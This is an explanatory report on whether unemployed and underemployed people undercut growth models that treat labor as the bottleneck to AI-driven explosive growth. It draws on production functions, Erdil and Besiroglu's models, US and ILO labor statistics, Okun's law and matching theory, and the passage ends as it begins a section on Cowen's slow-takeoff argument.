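# Does idle human labor undercut labor-bottleneck models of AI-driven growth?

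## Why do growth models treat labor as the bottleneck, and what is the objection from idle workers?

Economic growth is the rise over time in an economy's output of goods and services. Output per person in the United States grew by about 2 percent a year through the twentieth century, and double-digit growth has appeared mainly in countries catching up with richer ones, such as China and South Korea. Some AI researchers and company leaders now expect artificial intelligence to push growth in rich countries to 10 percent a year, or 30, or more. Most of these forecasts share a premise with standard growth models, which is that the supply of labor limits growth. This report calls that premise the labor bottleneck. Firms can build more machines and people can think up better methods, but nobody can double the number of workers in a year. An AI system that did a worker's job would remove that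 limit, because anyone with enough computer chips could copy it.

Unemployment seems to contradict the claim that labor is the bottleneck. The US unemployment rate was 4.3 percent in March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a labor force of about 165 million, that is about seven million people who wanted a job and did not have one. Total idle labor is larger, since it includes part-time workers who want more hours and people who have given up looking, and worldwide it is in the hundreds of millions. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also gives seven million as its central (and very rough) estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI's hardware could run in 2025. Employers have not found a use for seven million people, so it is not obvious why output should surge when a company adds seven million digital workers.

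### Output, workers and machines

A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output from its inputs. A common one for a rich country is

Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labor. Picture a small economy whose 100 machines and 100 workers produce 100 units a year. Double both inputs and output doubles, since the owners have in effect built a second copy of everything. Double the workers alone and output rises by 52 percent. Double the machines alone and it rises by 32 percent. The exponent on labor, 0.6, is the output elasticity of labor: one percent more labor yields about 0.6 percent more output while the other inputs stay fixed. Economists take it from the national accounts. If firms pay each worker what one more worker would add to output (the marginal product of labor), then wages absorb 60 percent of income, and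 workers in the United States do receive about that share.

Suppose the workforce stays at 100 while the inhabitants add machines a hundred at a time. The first extra hundred raises output by 32 units, the next by 23, and the one after that by 19. Returns diminish because there are more machines but no more people to run them. If the inhabitants invest a fifth of output and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, growth stops at about 317 machines and 159 units of output, because at that point all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines.

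Suppose the inhabitants then double their investment to two fifths of output. Output grows again for a while, then levels off at about 252 units. Economists call a one-time rise like this a level effect. In this economy, extra saving cannot produce a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows.

Lasting growth needs either a workforce that keeps expanding or methods that keep improving. In the formula, better methods raise total factor productivity, a multiplier on the inputs that measures output per unit of all inputs combined. But people have to discover those methods, and discovery gets harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), estimated that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. Models with this feature, called semi-endogenous growth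 models, tie long-run growth in income per person to growth in the number of researchers. Lasting growth therefore depends on growth in the number of people, which cannot exceed a few percent a year.

### What changes when investment can buy labor

An input is accumulable if its quantity rises when people reinvest output in it. Unlike machines, labor today is not accumulable, though it once came closer. In *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, Besiroglu describes a feedback loop that may have driven earlier accelerations in growth, in which more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. The loop broke once families stopped having more children as they grew richer. Besiroglu argues that electricity and the computer did not restore it because neither was a full substitute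 for a worker.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked what would happen if AI did close it. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. They compare with the earlier peak so that a rebound from a crash doesn't count. At 30 percent growth a year, the world economy would double in under three years.

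Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model holds technology fixed. Investment buys both machines and AI workers, where an AI worker is the amount of AI computation that does the work of one person. Because both inputs grow together, new machines always have AI workers to run them, returns don't diminish, and output can keep growing as long as people keep investing. The growth rate depends on the price of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that matching a human brain takes 10^15 computing operations per second, which comes to about $15,000 per worker at 2023 hardware prices. With a labor exponent of 0.7, an economy that invests a fifth of its output would then grow by 30 percent a year. If the brain estimate were ten times higher, which experts consider possible, the same formula would give about 6 percent. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and treats wear on the hardware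 as negligible. If chips lost 30 percent of their value each year, the economy would have to invest about 40 percent of its output to grow by the same 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu do not strongly endorse the result, which is best read as showing that cheap AI workers could be enough for rapid growth without any new ideas.

Their main argument puts the ideas back. It runs in rounds.

1. Output doubles, and people go on investing the same fractions of it, so spending on machines and on research doubles too.
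2. Doubling research raises productivity by about 25 percent. This comes from the data of Bloom and colleagues, in which one percent more research input yields roughly 0.32 percent more productivity.
3. If only machines are accumulable, twice the machines multiply output by 1.32, and the better ideas bring the total to about 1.65. A doubling has paid for less than another doubling. Each round is weaker than the last, and growth fades unless the population tops it up.
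4. If AI makes labor accumulable, machines and workers double together, output doubles, and the better ideas bring the total to about 2.5. A doubling has now paid for more than a doubling, so growth speeds up as the economy gets larger.

Economists call the property in the last step increasing returns to scale. It requires that the exponent on all accumulable inputs together, plus 0.32, exceed 1. The sum is 0.72 with machines alone and 1.32 with machines and AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the exponent only has to exceed 0.68, so land, energy and other inputs that investment cannot expand could account for almost a third of production without stopping the acceleration. Taken literally, the model implies that output becomes infinite on a finite date. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resource limits must eventually constrain growth, and argue only that it could pass 30 percent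 a year first. They put the odds of that happening this century at about even if AI can do most or all of the work people do.

Two months after their paper, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) described models of this family as balanced on a knife edge, since an exponent a little below 1 makes growth fade and one a little above makes output race to infinity. It also predicted that the 0.32 will drift toward zero as researchers multiply, unless a major technological breakthrough intervenes. If so, the accelerating loop disappears and only the frozen-technology model remains, which does sit on the knife edge. But an exponent slightly below 1 can slow growth very gradually. If a fixed input such as land accounts for 5 percent of production, growth (before wear and tear) falls by half only after the stock of machines and AI workers has grown about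 a millionfold. If it accounts for 30 percent, the same slowdown comes after a tenfold rise. The share of production that depends on things investment cannot expand therefore matters far more than whether the exponent is exactly 1.

AI could also raise growth to 30 percent a year through a level effect. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which AI takes over 90 percent of tasks and people move into the remaining 10 percent. Under moderate assumptions about how well one task can substitute for another, output rises 100-fold and then stops rising. If that takes 17 years or less, growth averages at least 30 percent a year over the period. They regard this as their least robust argument, partly because it assumes an unlimited supply of AI for automated tasks. In 2023 they estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

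The labor premise is explicit in this literature. Epoch AI writes that "growth is constrained by labor" because nobody can double the human population each year, whereas the number of AI chips can double. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, calls labor probably the only key input that cannot readily grow with the economy, so that growth is "bottlenecked by the population growth rate". The summary acknowledges that other bottlenecks may already exist, or may appear soon after AI takes over human work. *The AI industrial explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes that AI and robotic workers already exist and use about as much computation as a human brain, then examines how fast physical capital could expand.

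Even economists who reject the forecasts accept this piece of the reasoning. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think 4 to 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, because they doubt that all five assumptions behind the faster forecasts will hold. But they also show that the kind of model they teach undergraduates can generate a growth explosion from innocuous-looking numbers. They explain that automation replaces labor with capital, which eases diminishing returns and "removes labor as a bottleneck on growth".

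### The objection in three versions

The objection from idle workers is made mainly in informal debate. The closest published arguments are narrower and correspond to different versions of the objection, so it helps to distinguish and name these versions.

The scarcity version takes idle people as proof that labor is not scarce.

1. If labor held output back, employers would hire everyone available, because each extra worker would add output worth having.
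2. Hundreds of millions of people want work, or more hours, and cannot get it.
3. So labor does not hold output back, and AI workers would remove a limit that is not there.

The argument rests on its opening premise, and a thought experiment by Clancy (in Clancy and Besiroglu) shows how that premise can fail. Suppose that inventing new technology requires many tasks, all of them essential, and that machines take over half of them, putting the people who did those tasks out of work. The machines finish their half very quickly, but technology advances no faster than before, because the other half still takes people as long as it ever did. Many people are idle, yet there is a shortage of people who can do the remaining tasks. Once the displaced workers retrain for those tasks, each task has twice the workforce and progress takes half the time.

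The weak-response version concerns what happens to output when labor becomes more plentiful.

1. Forecasts of AI-driven growth need output to rise strongly when the quantity of labor rises.
2. Where labor has been plentiful, extra workers have added little.
3. So extra AI workers will add little too.

A related critique from the Foundation for American Innovation argues that a larger stock of AI workers would run into diminishing returns. It gives Qatar as an example, arguing that migrants there have poor conditions because their supply is almost unlimited and one more guest worker is worth very little to an employer. This is weak evidence, because rules that tie migrants to an employer can produce bad conditions however much the workers add to output. But the underlying economics is sound and already part of the production function, in which doubling the number of workers while holding machines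 fixed lowers the marginal product of labor by 24 percent. In Erdil and Besiroglu's models, the stock of machines does not stay fixed, because part of each year's investment goes into it.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *In praise of job destruction*, goes further and suggests that surplus labor has held India back. Its examples are automatic doors, which India has little reason to install when doormen are readily available, and genetically modified crops, which on one account India has passed over because they need less tending. The post presents this as a conjecture. If it were correct, cheap labor would not only add little but also weaken the incentive to improve methods, and proponents of labor-bottleneck models would have to explain why cheap AI labor would not do the same.

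The same-obstacles version asks why idle people are idle.

1. Something other than a shortage of people keeps idle people out of work: too little spending, too few machines, the wrong skills, or rules that discourage hiring.
2. AI workers would enter the same economy and meet the same obstacles.
3. So many AI workers would stand idle as well, and output would not rise in step with their number.

The Foundation for American Innovation critique comes close to this version when it turns to demand. Because people are the final buyers of what an economy makes, the critique argues, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital. It then largely withdraws the point by treating spending shortfalls as temporary and correctable by central banks and governments. Moll and Imas also say that a growth explosion would need buyers,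 and they add that AI is different from dropping a million new workers into the economy. If so, optimists cannot assume that AI workers would raise output as human newcomers do, nor can sceptics assume that they would be held back by whatever keeps people unemployed.

### Two meanings of "bottleneck"

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "bottleneck." Calling labor the bottleneck can mean that no worker is spare, so a firm that wants to expand finds nobody to hire. It can also mean that investment cannot increase the supply of labor. In a valley with some fallow fields, land is a bottleneck only in the second sense. The farmers have land to spare, but reinvesting the harvest cannot make the valley bigger. Ploughing the fallow fields raises the harvest once, and after that the size of the valley limits the farmers again.

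The growth models need only the claim that investment cannot increase the supply of labor. Comparing AI with earlier technologies, Erdil and Besiroglu single out labor as both a main driver of production and "non-accumulable". This does not require full employment, so they could concede every premise about idle people in the scarcity version without changing their equations.

Growth models can treat labor as the bottleneck even when some workers are idle, because the supply of idle workers is limited and hiring them raises the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. With technology fixed, output that grows by 30 percent a year needs machines and workers that both grow by 30 percent a year. If a country had idle labor equal to a tenth of its workforce, with the right skills and in the right places, employers would run out of people to hire in between four and five months.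 Idle workers do refute the claim that growth is slow because there is literally nobody left to employ, and slogans about labor constraints can sometimes be read that way. But they are almost no evidence against the claim that investment in machines cannot sustain rapid growth without a growing workforce.

The objection that output responds weakly to extra labor is the more serious one for these models, because being able to multiply an input matters little if output barely rises with it. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the places with plentiful workers lacked. A lack of machines would not undermine the models, since investment supplies machines and AI workers together. But if those places lacked something investment does not supply, such as working institutions or knowledge of how to run a modern firm, then adding millions of AI workers could bring the same disappointing result.

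The same-obstacles version of the objection also still applies after the change of meaning, since AI workers that a company can build but nobody can use add nothing to output. Its strength depends on the obstacle. An unemployed welder who lives 500 miles from the nearest vacancy faces an obstacle that software does not. But a firm that has stopped hiring because its customers have stopped buying has no more use for an AI worker than for a human one, unless the AI worker is cheap enough to bring the customers back.

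## How many people are idle, and how much would employing them add to output?

The scarcity version of the objection starts from the many people who want work and do not have it. Their importance for growth models depends on how much they could produce, and official counts allow a rough estimate of that.

### Idle labor in the United States

The main US figures come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. A person counts as unemployed only if they did no work in the survey week, were available to start a job, and had actively looked for one in the previous four weeks. People expecting recall from a layoff need not have looked. In October 2026, 7.07 million people were unemployed, or 4.1 percent of the labor force (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). The rate fell to 4.0 percent in November (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped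 to 4%*, 2026).

The headline unemployment rate leaves out most of what people mean by underemployment, because anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' broader rate, U-6, adds 4.84 million part-time workers who would prefer full-time jobs and 1.64 million people who want a job and have looked in the past year, but not in the past four weeks. The total is 13.5 million people, or 7.9 percent, down from 8.2 percent in April, according to its *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026).

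U-6 overstates lost work in one way and understates it in another. It counts a cashier who works 25 hours a week and wants 40 the same as someone with no job. But it omits about 4.4 million people who say they want a job and either have not looked for one in the past year or could not start one now. In total, 6.0 million people outside the labor force want a job, including those in U-6.

The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, a research organization, gives a much larger figure. It estimates that 23.5 percent of the U.S. labor force is "functionally unemployed," as reported in *Nearly One in Four in U.S. Labor Force Is Functionally Unemployed* (The Intellectualist, 2026). This may be a good measure of hardship, but it overstates idle labor because it includes people who earn too little, many of whom already work full time.

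### Idle labor in the world

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, applies a similar test worldwide. It projects 186 million unemployed people in 2026, or 4.9 percent of the world's labor force (Lennon 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*). Its jobs gap counts everyone who wants paid work but cannot get it, including people who have not been searching. The trade publication People Matters reports that this gap is 408 million, so the unemployment rate leaves out more than half of the people without jobs who want one.

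Neither number includes people who have some work but want more. The ILO counts them in its composite rate of labor underutilization, which was about 13 percent in 2019, or some 470 million people. Roughly 165 million of the 470 million had jobs but wanted more paid hours.

All these measures work badly where most people farm or work informally, that is, without registration or social insurance. The ILO counts anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week as employed. In a country without unemployment benefits, few people can afford to do nothing, so a man who loses his job might sell fruit at the roadside, or help on a family plot where an extra worker adds little to the harvest, and surveys record him as employed. According to CrackitToday's summary of ILO figures, the 2026 total is 2.1 billion informal workers, about 58 percent of everyone with a job.

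Most of these people are not idle, and many work very long hours. Their work produces little, which raises the separate question of why plentiful labor has not made poor countries grow fast. But some unknown fraction of them could leave their present work without noticeably reducing output, and a fair estimate has to account for them.

### What employing them would add

With Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6, the US calculation runs as follows.

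1. In October 163.6 million people had jobs.
2. Of the 7.07 million unemployed, 2.17 million had been out of work for less than five weeks. Many of them were between jobs, as some people are in any economy, so leave them out. That leaves 4.9 million.
3. Add all 6.0 million people outside the labor force who want a job.
4. Give each involuntary part-timer another 15 hours a week. The average private-sector week is 34.4 hours, so 4.84 million people with 15 more hours supply as much labor as 2.1 million average workers.
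5. The total is 13 million workers, or 8 percent of current employment.

Eight percent more labor, with no new machines or buildings, raises output by 4.7 percent. If people keep investing the same share of output, the stock of machines then grows until each worker has as much equipment as before and output is up by the full 8 percent. In the small economy described earlier, where a tenth of the machines wear out each year, closing half of the gap between 4.7 and 8 percent takes eleven or twelve years.

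This estimate is generous. It assumes unemployment would fall to about 1.2 percent of the labor force, a rate the United States last recorded in 1944, during wartime mobilization. It also assumes that idle people would be as productive as the average worker, which is probably not true. In October the unemployment rate was 5.8 percent for adults over 25 who had not finished high school and 2.6 percent for those with a bachelor's degree. Hiring also tends to reach the people who are easiest to employ first. Berger (2026) points out in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that nearly all of the past year's fall in unemployment was among people out of work for 14 weeks or less, while the number out of work for longer has not changed. If the 13 million produced two-thirds as much as the average worker, output would rise 3.1 percent at first and 5.3 percent eventually.

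The ILO's figures imply that about 3.6 billion people worldwide are in work, so filling the whole jobs gap would add 11.3 percent to the workforce. Assuming average productivity for the new workers and fixed capital, that would raise world output by 6.6 percent. Longer hours for the underemployed would add roughly another percentage point, if there are still about 165 million of them.

But most idle people live in poor countries, so average productivity overstates what they would add to output. A new worker in Lagos or Dhaka would have far less equipment to work with than one in Osaka, and would produce less as a result. Suppose that output per worker where the idle live is a third of the world average, a round number for illustration. Employing all 408 million would then raise world output by a little over 2 percent at first, and by less than 4 percent once local investment had caught up.

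| Who gets work | Extra labor, in average workers | Output gain, capital fixed | Output gain, capital adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all idle US labor, at average productivity | 8.0% | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| The same people, at two-thirds of the average | 5.3% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| The world's jobs gap, at average productivity | 11.3% | 6.6% | 11.3% |
| The same people, at a third of the average | 3.8% | 2.2% | 3.8% |

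Including informal workers who are effectively idle does not change the order of magnitude of the output gain. If one informal worker in five, or 420 million people, now contributes nothing, putting them to work along with everyone in the jobs gap would add 26 percent to the number of people who contribute. With capital fixed, world output would rise by 15 percent if the new workers had average productivity and by about 5 percent if they had a third of it. Either change would be enormous for the people concerned, but it would happen only once.

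### How much labor 30 percent growth needs

By the same formula, a year of explosive growth, with output rising by 30 percent, would take 55 percent more labor if capital stayed fixed, since 1.55^0.6 is 1.30. In the United States that means 90 million additional workers in the first year, about seven times the whole idle pool. A second year at the same pace would take another 55 percent of the enlarged workforce, or 139 million more. Employment would then be about 390 million, which exceeds the civilian population aged 16 and over, now 276 million.

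If machines also grew by 30 percent a year, the idle pool would last about three and a half months. The pool is large, however, relative to ordinary growth. Berger finds that the US labor force grew by 337,000 over the past year, using an experimental series that corrects for changes in official population estimates. The published series shows a fall of a million, which Berger attributes to the Bureau not revising its older figures. At 337,000 a year, adding 13 million people would take almost forty years. The idle pool therefore matters a great deal to a government planning for 2 percent growth, but it makes almost no difference in a model of 30 percent growth.

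By the same arithmetic, the seven million digital workers in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI would raise US output by about 2.5 percent with capital fixed, if each did everything an average employee does. The growth models do not predict a surge from an addition of that size, and there is no reason to expect one.

The gains become large only if the number of AI workers keeps doubling. The first doubling, from 7 to 14 million, adds 2.4 percent to output. The fifth, from 112 to 224 million, adds 23 percent, because AI workers by then outnumber human ones. As the human share of the workforce shrinks, each further doubling comes close to doubling total effective labor, which would raise output by about 52 percent even without new machines. No government could do the same with unemployed people, because the US pool has only 13 million workers and would run out before the first doubling was complete.

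### A check against Okun's law

The calculations so far rest on a production function, but economists have also directly observed how output changes when unemployment falls. In 1962 the American economist Arthur Okun reported that each percentage point of unemployment above 4 percent had been accompanied by an output shortfall of about 3 percent. Later estimates of this relationship, known as Okun's law, are mostly nearer 2 percent for the United States.

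Taken at face value, Okun's law implies that lowering the unemployment rate by one point raises output by 2 percent. That is more than three times the gain implied by the growth models. A one-point drop means about 1 percent more people in work, and with a labor exponent of 0.6 in the production function, that adds about 0.6 percent to output.

The gap exists because unemployment is one of several things that change together when business picks up. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, explains in Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) that employers first give more hours to the staff they already have, since that is faster and cheaper than hiring. Once they can't add more hours, Berger says in the same piece, they turn to the unemployed, and eventually to people who are not looking for work. Much of the extra labor in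 an upswing therefore never shows up as a fall in unemployment. In November alone, for instance, involuntary part-time work fell by 8 percent while employers cut 6,000 jobs.

Firms also have idle equipment that they can use when business picks up. A half-empty restaurant fills its tables without buying more, and a factory adds a shift. If a one-point fall in unemployment comes with 1.5 percent more total hours worked and 2 percent more intensive use of equipment, the production function gives 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2, or 1.7 percent more output. These numbers are invented, but they show how an ordinary labor exponent can be consistent with an Okun coefficient of about 2. The rest of the increase could come from employees whom firms kept on through the quiet months without enough for them to do.

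The two methods give similar estimates for the US pool. Employing the 4.9 million people who have been unemployed for five weeks or more would cut the unemployment rate by about 2.9 points. At Okun's ratio of two percent of output per point, that would add 5.7 percent to output, compared with 4.7 percent from the direct sum. Okun's ratio is probably too high here because it describes recoveries, when many machines are also idle. Near full capacity, the extra hours have to share equipment that is already in use, and the return should fall back toward 0.6 percent of output for each percent of labor.

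Okun's law does not support the idea that AI workers would raise output by 2 percent for each 1 percent they add to the workforce. The coefficient includes the effect of putting idle equipment back to work, and new AI workers would not come with idle equipment to use.

### What the size of the pool settles

Employing nearly everyone who wants work would add between 3 and 8 percent to US output and perhaps 2 to 11 percent to world output, depending on how productive the new workers are and how long investment has had to catch up. The growth models can accommodate a one-time gain of that size, so the scarcity version fails as an argument against them.

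But a small pool of idle workers does not prove that labor is scarce. In a note that Rainey quotes, Carl Weinberg, chief economist at the research firm High Frequency Economics, welcomed the November jobs report because "few idle folks are available to put to work to make more GDP." But Rainey also reports that hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent. Employers competing hard for the last available workers would normally have to offer larger raises.

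The sums also leave out the obstacles that the same-obstacles version is about. They assume that each idle person has the skills to do a job, an employer who wants to hire them, and customers who will buy what they make.

The estimates above assume an exponent of 0.6. If the weak-response version is right, and one percent more labor adds only 0.2 percent to output, employing nearly all idle Americans would raise output by 1.5 percent instead of 4.7. But a single year of 30 percent growth with capital fixed would require 271 percent more labor instead of 55. A low exponent would therefore make unemployment a poorer guide to whether labor is the bottleneck, and it would weaken the forecasts far more than unemployment could.

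## Why do people stay idle, and would the same causes hold back AI workers?

The objection that AI workers would face the same obstacles as idle people depends on which obstacles keep people out of work, because AI workers would avoid some of them but not others.

### Jobs and job seekers that miss each other

In October 2026, when 7.07 million Americans were unemployed, employers had 7.7 million job openings, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026). Neither a shortage of jobs nor a shortage of workers can explain this on its own.

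The standard explanation comes from Peter Diamond, Dale Mortensen and Christopher Pissarides, who shared the 2010 Nobel prize in economics for it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Illustrated information* summarizes their theory for the public. Employers and job seekers spend time and money finding each other, so some jobs and some people are always waiting. Models in this tradition use a matching function, which gives the number of hires M from the number of job seekers U and the number of openings V. *Modeling Migration-Induced Unemployment* (2023) uses a common form:

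M = μ × U^η × V^(1−η)

Here μ measures how well the market matches job seekers with openings, and η, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly hires depend on the number of seekers. Doubling both seekers and openings doubles hires, so a seeker's chances of finding a job depend on the ratio of openings to seekers. Economists call this ratio tightness, and it was about 1.1 in October. When tightness rises, people find jobs faster and employers take longer to fill openings.

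Suppose that 1.2 percent of employed people lose their jobs each month and 28 percent of the unemployed find one, which are round numbers that reproduce October's unemployment rate. Unemployment settles where the two flows are equal, at 1.2 / (1.2 + 28), or 4.1 percent of the labor force. It stays at that level even though every unemployed person eventually finds work. Job openings also turn over. Employers made 5.4 million hires in October, so if every hire filled an advertised job, the average opening lasted about six weeks.

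This kind of idleness does not show that labor is abundant. A city always has some flats empty between tenants, even when housing is scarce.

An article on the economics site VoxEU attributes search frictions to employers' and workers' poor information about each other, differences in what they want, slow mobility and coordination failures. AI workers mostly avoid the information and mobility problems. A company that has tried one copy of a system knows roughly what the next copy will do, and it can start a thousand more the same afternoon without interviews. But it still has to learn which of its tasks the system does well and reorganize the work around it. It does that once per task, not once per worker, so the search delays the use of AI workers but doesn't keep a steady fraction of them idle.

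Job seekers also turn down offers below the lowest wage they will accept, which depends on their benefits, their savings and their chance of finding something better soon. The equivalent for an AI worker is the price below which its owner would rather rent the chips to somebody else. That price is low. Epoch AI estimates that a debugging task that takes a software engineer an hour and costs $50 to $100 would cost $1 to $10 with OpenAI's GPT-5.

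### Pay that does not fall, and jobs that do not exist

Wages rarely fall when people are out of work. If they did, employers would keep hiring until everyone who wanted a job had one. Employers fear that a pay cut will hurt the morale of the staff they keep, and contracts and minimum wages rule out some cuts. On the blog Marginal Revolution (2017), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that sticky wages cannot be the main explanation for unemployment, because someone without a job has no current wage to get stuck. Cowen wrote that serious research on unemployment uses matching models.

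The standard matching model, however, fails to reproduce how much unemployment swings between good years and bad, as *Responses of Unemployment to Productivity Changes for a General Matching Technology* (2023) describes. In the model, firms and new hires bargain over pay, so when business worsens, pay falls too. Hiring stays nearly as profitable as before, and unemployment barely rises. The survey Cowen was recommending, by Lars Ljungqvist and Thomas Sargent, lists sticky wages among several repairs. For this repair to work, the wage offered to new hires has to be sticky. An employer can have a going rate for a job before anyone fills it, so Cowen's objection does not rule out the idea.

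Michaillat (2012), in *Do Matching Frictions Explain Unemployment?*, combined sticky wages with diminishing returns to labor to produce job rationing, a shortage of jobs that would remain even if recruiting were free and instant. In the production function with a labor exponent of 0.6, firms hire until the next worker would add only as much as the wage. If a downturn cuts the value of what workers produce by 2 percent while wages and the stock of machines stay the same, the last few workers add less than their wage. Output per extra worker rises only slowly as the workforce shrinks, so firms have to cut about 5 percent of their staff before the last worker again adds as much as the wage. The people they let go cannot all find work again by searching harder, because they are competing for too few jobs.

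In a slump like that, employers have plenty of applicants and recruit cheaply, so search frictions matter little. Michaillat finds that rationing drives the rise in unemployment during recessions. A later paper with a simpler method, *Frictional and Non‐Frictional Unemployment in a Labor Market with Matching Frictions*, attributes around 36 percent of US unemployment over the whole period it studies to frictions and the rest to a lack of jobs. Such splits depend heavily on the modeler's wage rule, and the 36 percent is an average over good and bad years. The frictional share is probably higher when openings outnumber the unemployed, as they did this October.

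Economists have also used Michaillat's model to study the arrival of new workers, which makes it useful for thinking about AI workers. When migrants enter the standard matching model, firms open proportionally more jobs and the unemployment rate returns to its original level. *Modeling Migration-Induced Unemployment* finds that migration raises unemployment only when jobs are rationed, as in Michaillat's model.

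AI workers that cost as much as people would be like migrants arriving in a labor market where jobs are rationed. They would displace somebody or stand idle, and output would hardly change. But their price can fall. With machines held fixed and a labor exponent of 0.6, halving the cost of labor makes it worthwhile for firms to use 5.7 times as much of it. Sticky pay therefore doesn't stop firms from using cheap AI workers, and diminishing returns are an obstacle only until investment provides more equipment. The 5.7 figure rests on two large assumptions, that AI can do every job and that customers will buy nearly three times as much output.

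### Too few customers

*An Economical Business-Cycle Model* (2019) isolates the unemployment that comes from weak spending. It compares the output customers would buy if recruiting cost nothing with what the whole labor force could make. The shortfall, as a share of capacity, is Keynesian unemployment. If 100 workers could make 100 units and customers would buy 96, Keynesian unemployment is 4 percent. Recruiting costs add further unemployment, which is called frictional.

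The same problem applies fully to AI workers. Adding ten of them, each as productive as a person, raises capacity to 110. In the model, demand depends on the real interest rate and on how keen customers are to hold wealth, not on capacity. Customers therefore still want 96, and 13 percent of the enlarged workforce has nothing to do. A central bank can close the gap by cutting interest rates, if it has room to cut.

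This difficulty does not arise in Erdil and Besiroglu's growth models, which assume that people invest all the income they do not consume, so every unit of output has a buyer. That assumption is reasonable over decades but not for any particular year. It also leaves out the possibility that AI itself causes a slump by taking away the wages that people spend.

### The wrong skills or the wrong place

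An unemployed cook can't fill a hospital's opening for a nurse. *Mismatch Unemployment* (Şahin, Song and colleagues, 2014) estimated the effect of such mismatch by comparing where American job seekers were looking for work with the distribution of seekers across industries and occupations that would have produced the most hires. Mismatch explained at most a third of the rise in unemployment around the Great Recession of 2008, and geography played no apparent part.

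Marinescu and Rathelot (2018), in *Mismatch Unemployment and the Geography of Job Search*, also found that geography explains little unemployment, using data on online applications. Job seekers were about 35 percent less likely to apply for a job ten miles away than for one nearby. But most people already live close enough to suitable openings that moving job seekers to the best possible places would have lowered unemployment by only about 5 percent. A reduction of that size would take October's rate from 4.1 to 3.9 percent.

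Distance does not hold back an AI worker that needs only a screen, though a task like wiring a house also needs a robot on site. People have different skills, so a new kind of job usually suits somebody, whereas all copies of one AI system have the same gaps. Skill mismatch accounts for only part of an unemployment rate of about 4 percent among people, but it would keep every copy of an AI system out of a task until the developer closed the gap.

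### Would people work more for higher pay?

The labor supply elasticity is the percentage increase in work that results from a one percent rise in take-home pay. *Are Micro and Macro Labor Supply Elasticities Consistent?* (Chetty, Guren and colleagues, 2011) reviews studies that measured it using tax changes and similar events. For a lasting rise in pay, its summary figures are 0.3 for the hours of people who already work and 0.25 for whether people work at all. Together, these imply that a 10 percent raise leads to 5 or 6 percent more work. That estimate is on the high side, because the figures leave out people's tendency to work less as they get richer.

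Low elasticities of labor supply support the growth models' claim that nobody can expand labor quickly. With machines fixed, increasing output by 30 percent in a year takes 55 percent more labor. At an elasticity of 0.55, employers would have to more than double pay to get that labor from the existing population. Yet an additional worker would be worth 16 percent less to them, because more workers would be sharing the same machines.

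These estimates, however, describe how much work people choose to offer, not whether any workers are spare. The 7.07 million unemployed already offer work at today's pay, so a country could have a very low labor supply elasticity and mass unemployment at once. The labor supply elasticity also differs from the output elasticity of labor, which measures what an extra worker produces once hired.

Some economists have explained recessions partly by people choosing to work less when pay is low. For that to account for the observed fall in total hours, the decision whether to work would have to be about ten times more sensitive to pay than it was in the studies Chetty and colleagues reviewed. Most people who lose work in a recession evidently do not choose to, which fits the explanation that there are too few jobs.

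### How many AI workers could there be?

Epoch AI's figure of seven million digital workers for OpenAI is an estimate of supply, not of how many would have useful work to do. To get this figure, Epoch AI first estimated how much text OpenAI's systems produce, counted in tokens (fragments of about three quarters of a word).

1. From hardware: OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
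2. From use: ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day at perhaps 4,000 tokens each. With business customers added, that makes about 20 trillion.

The combined estimate is 19 trillion tokens a day, which Epoch AI converted into workers in two ways. The first assumes that people think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which implies 80 million workers. The second uses software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. After weighing both methods, Epoch AI arrived at a central figure of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

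An interval that wide rules out very little, and the estimate is for GPT-5 on September 2025 hardware. It also applies only to tasks that AI can do, because free chips provide no AI workers for tasks outside the system's abilities. Epoch AI says explicitly that OpenAI could not have taken over the jobs of seven million people.

The count based on use reflects some demand, because ChatGPT generates a message only when somebody asks for one. In that narrow sense, OpenAI's digital workers already had work. But a chat answer is much weaker evidence of a useful job than a wage is, since a user may ask for something they would never pay a person to do.

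### Cowen's argument that people become the bottleneck

Even if AI workers are cheap and numerous and customers have money to spend, Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, expects AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to growth. Cowen describes this number as very much a guess. The argument rests on the people and institutions that AI has to work with, not on doubts about the technology.

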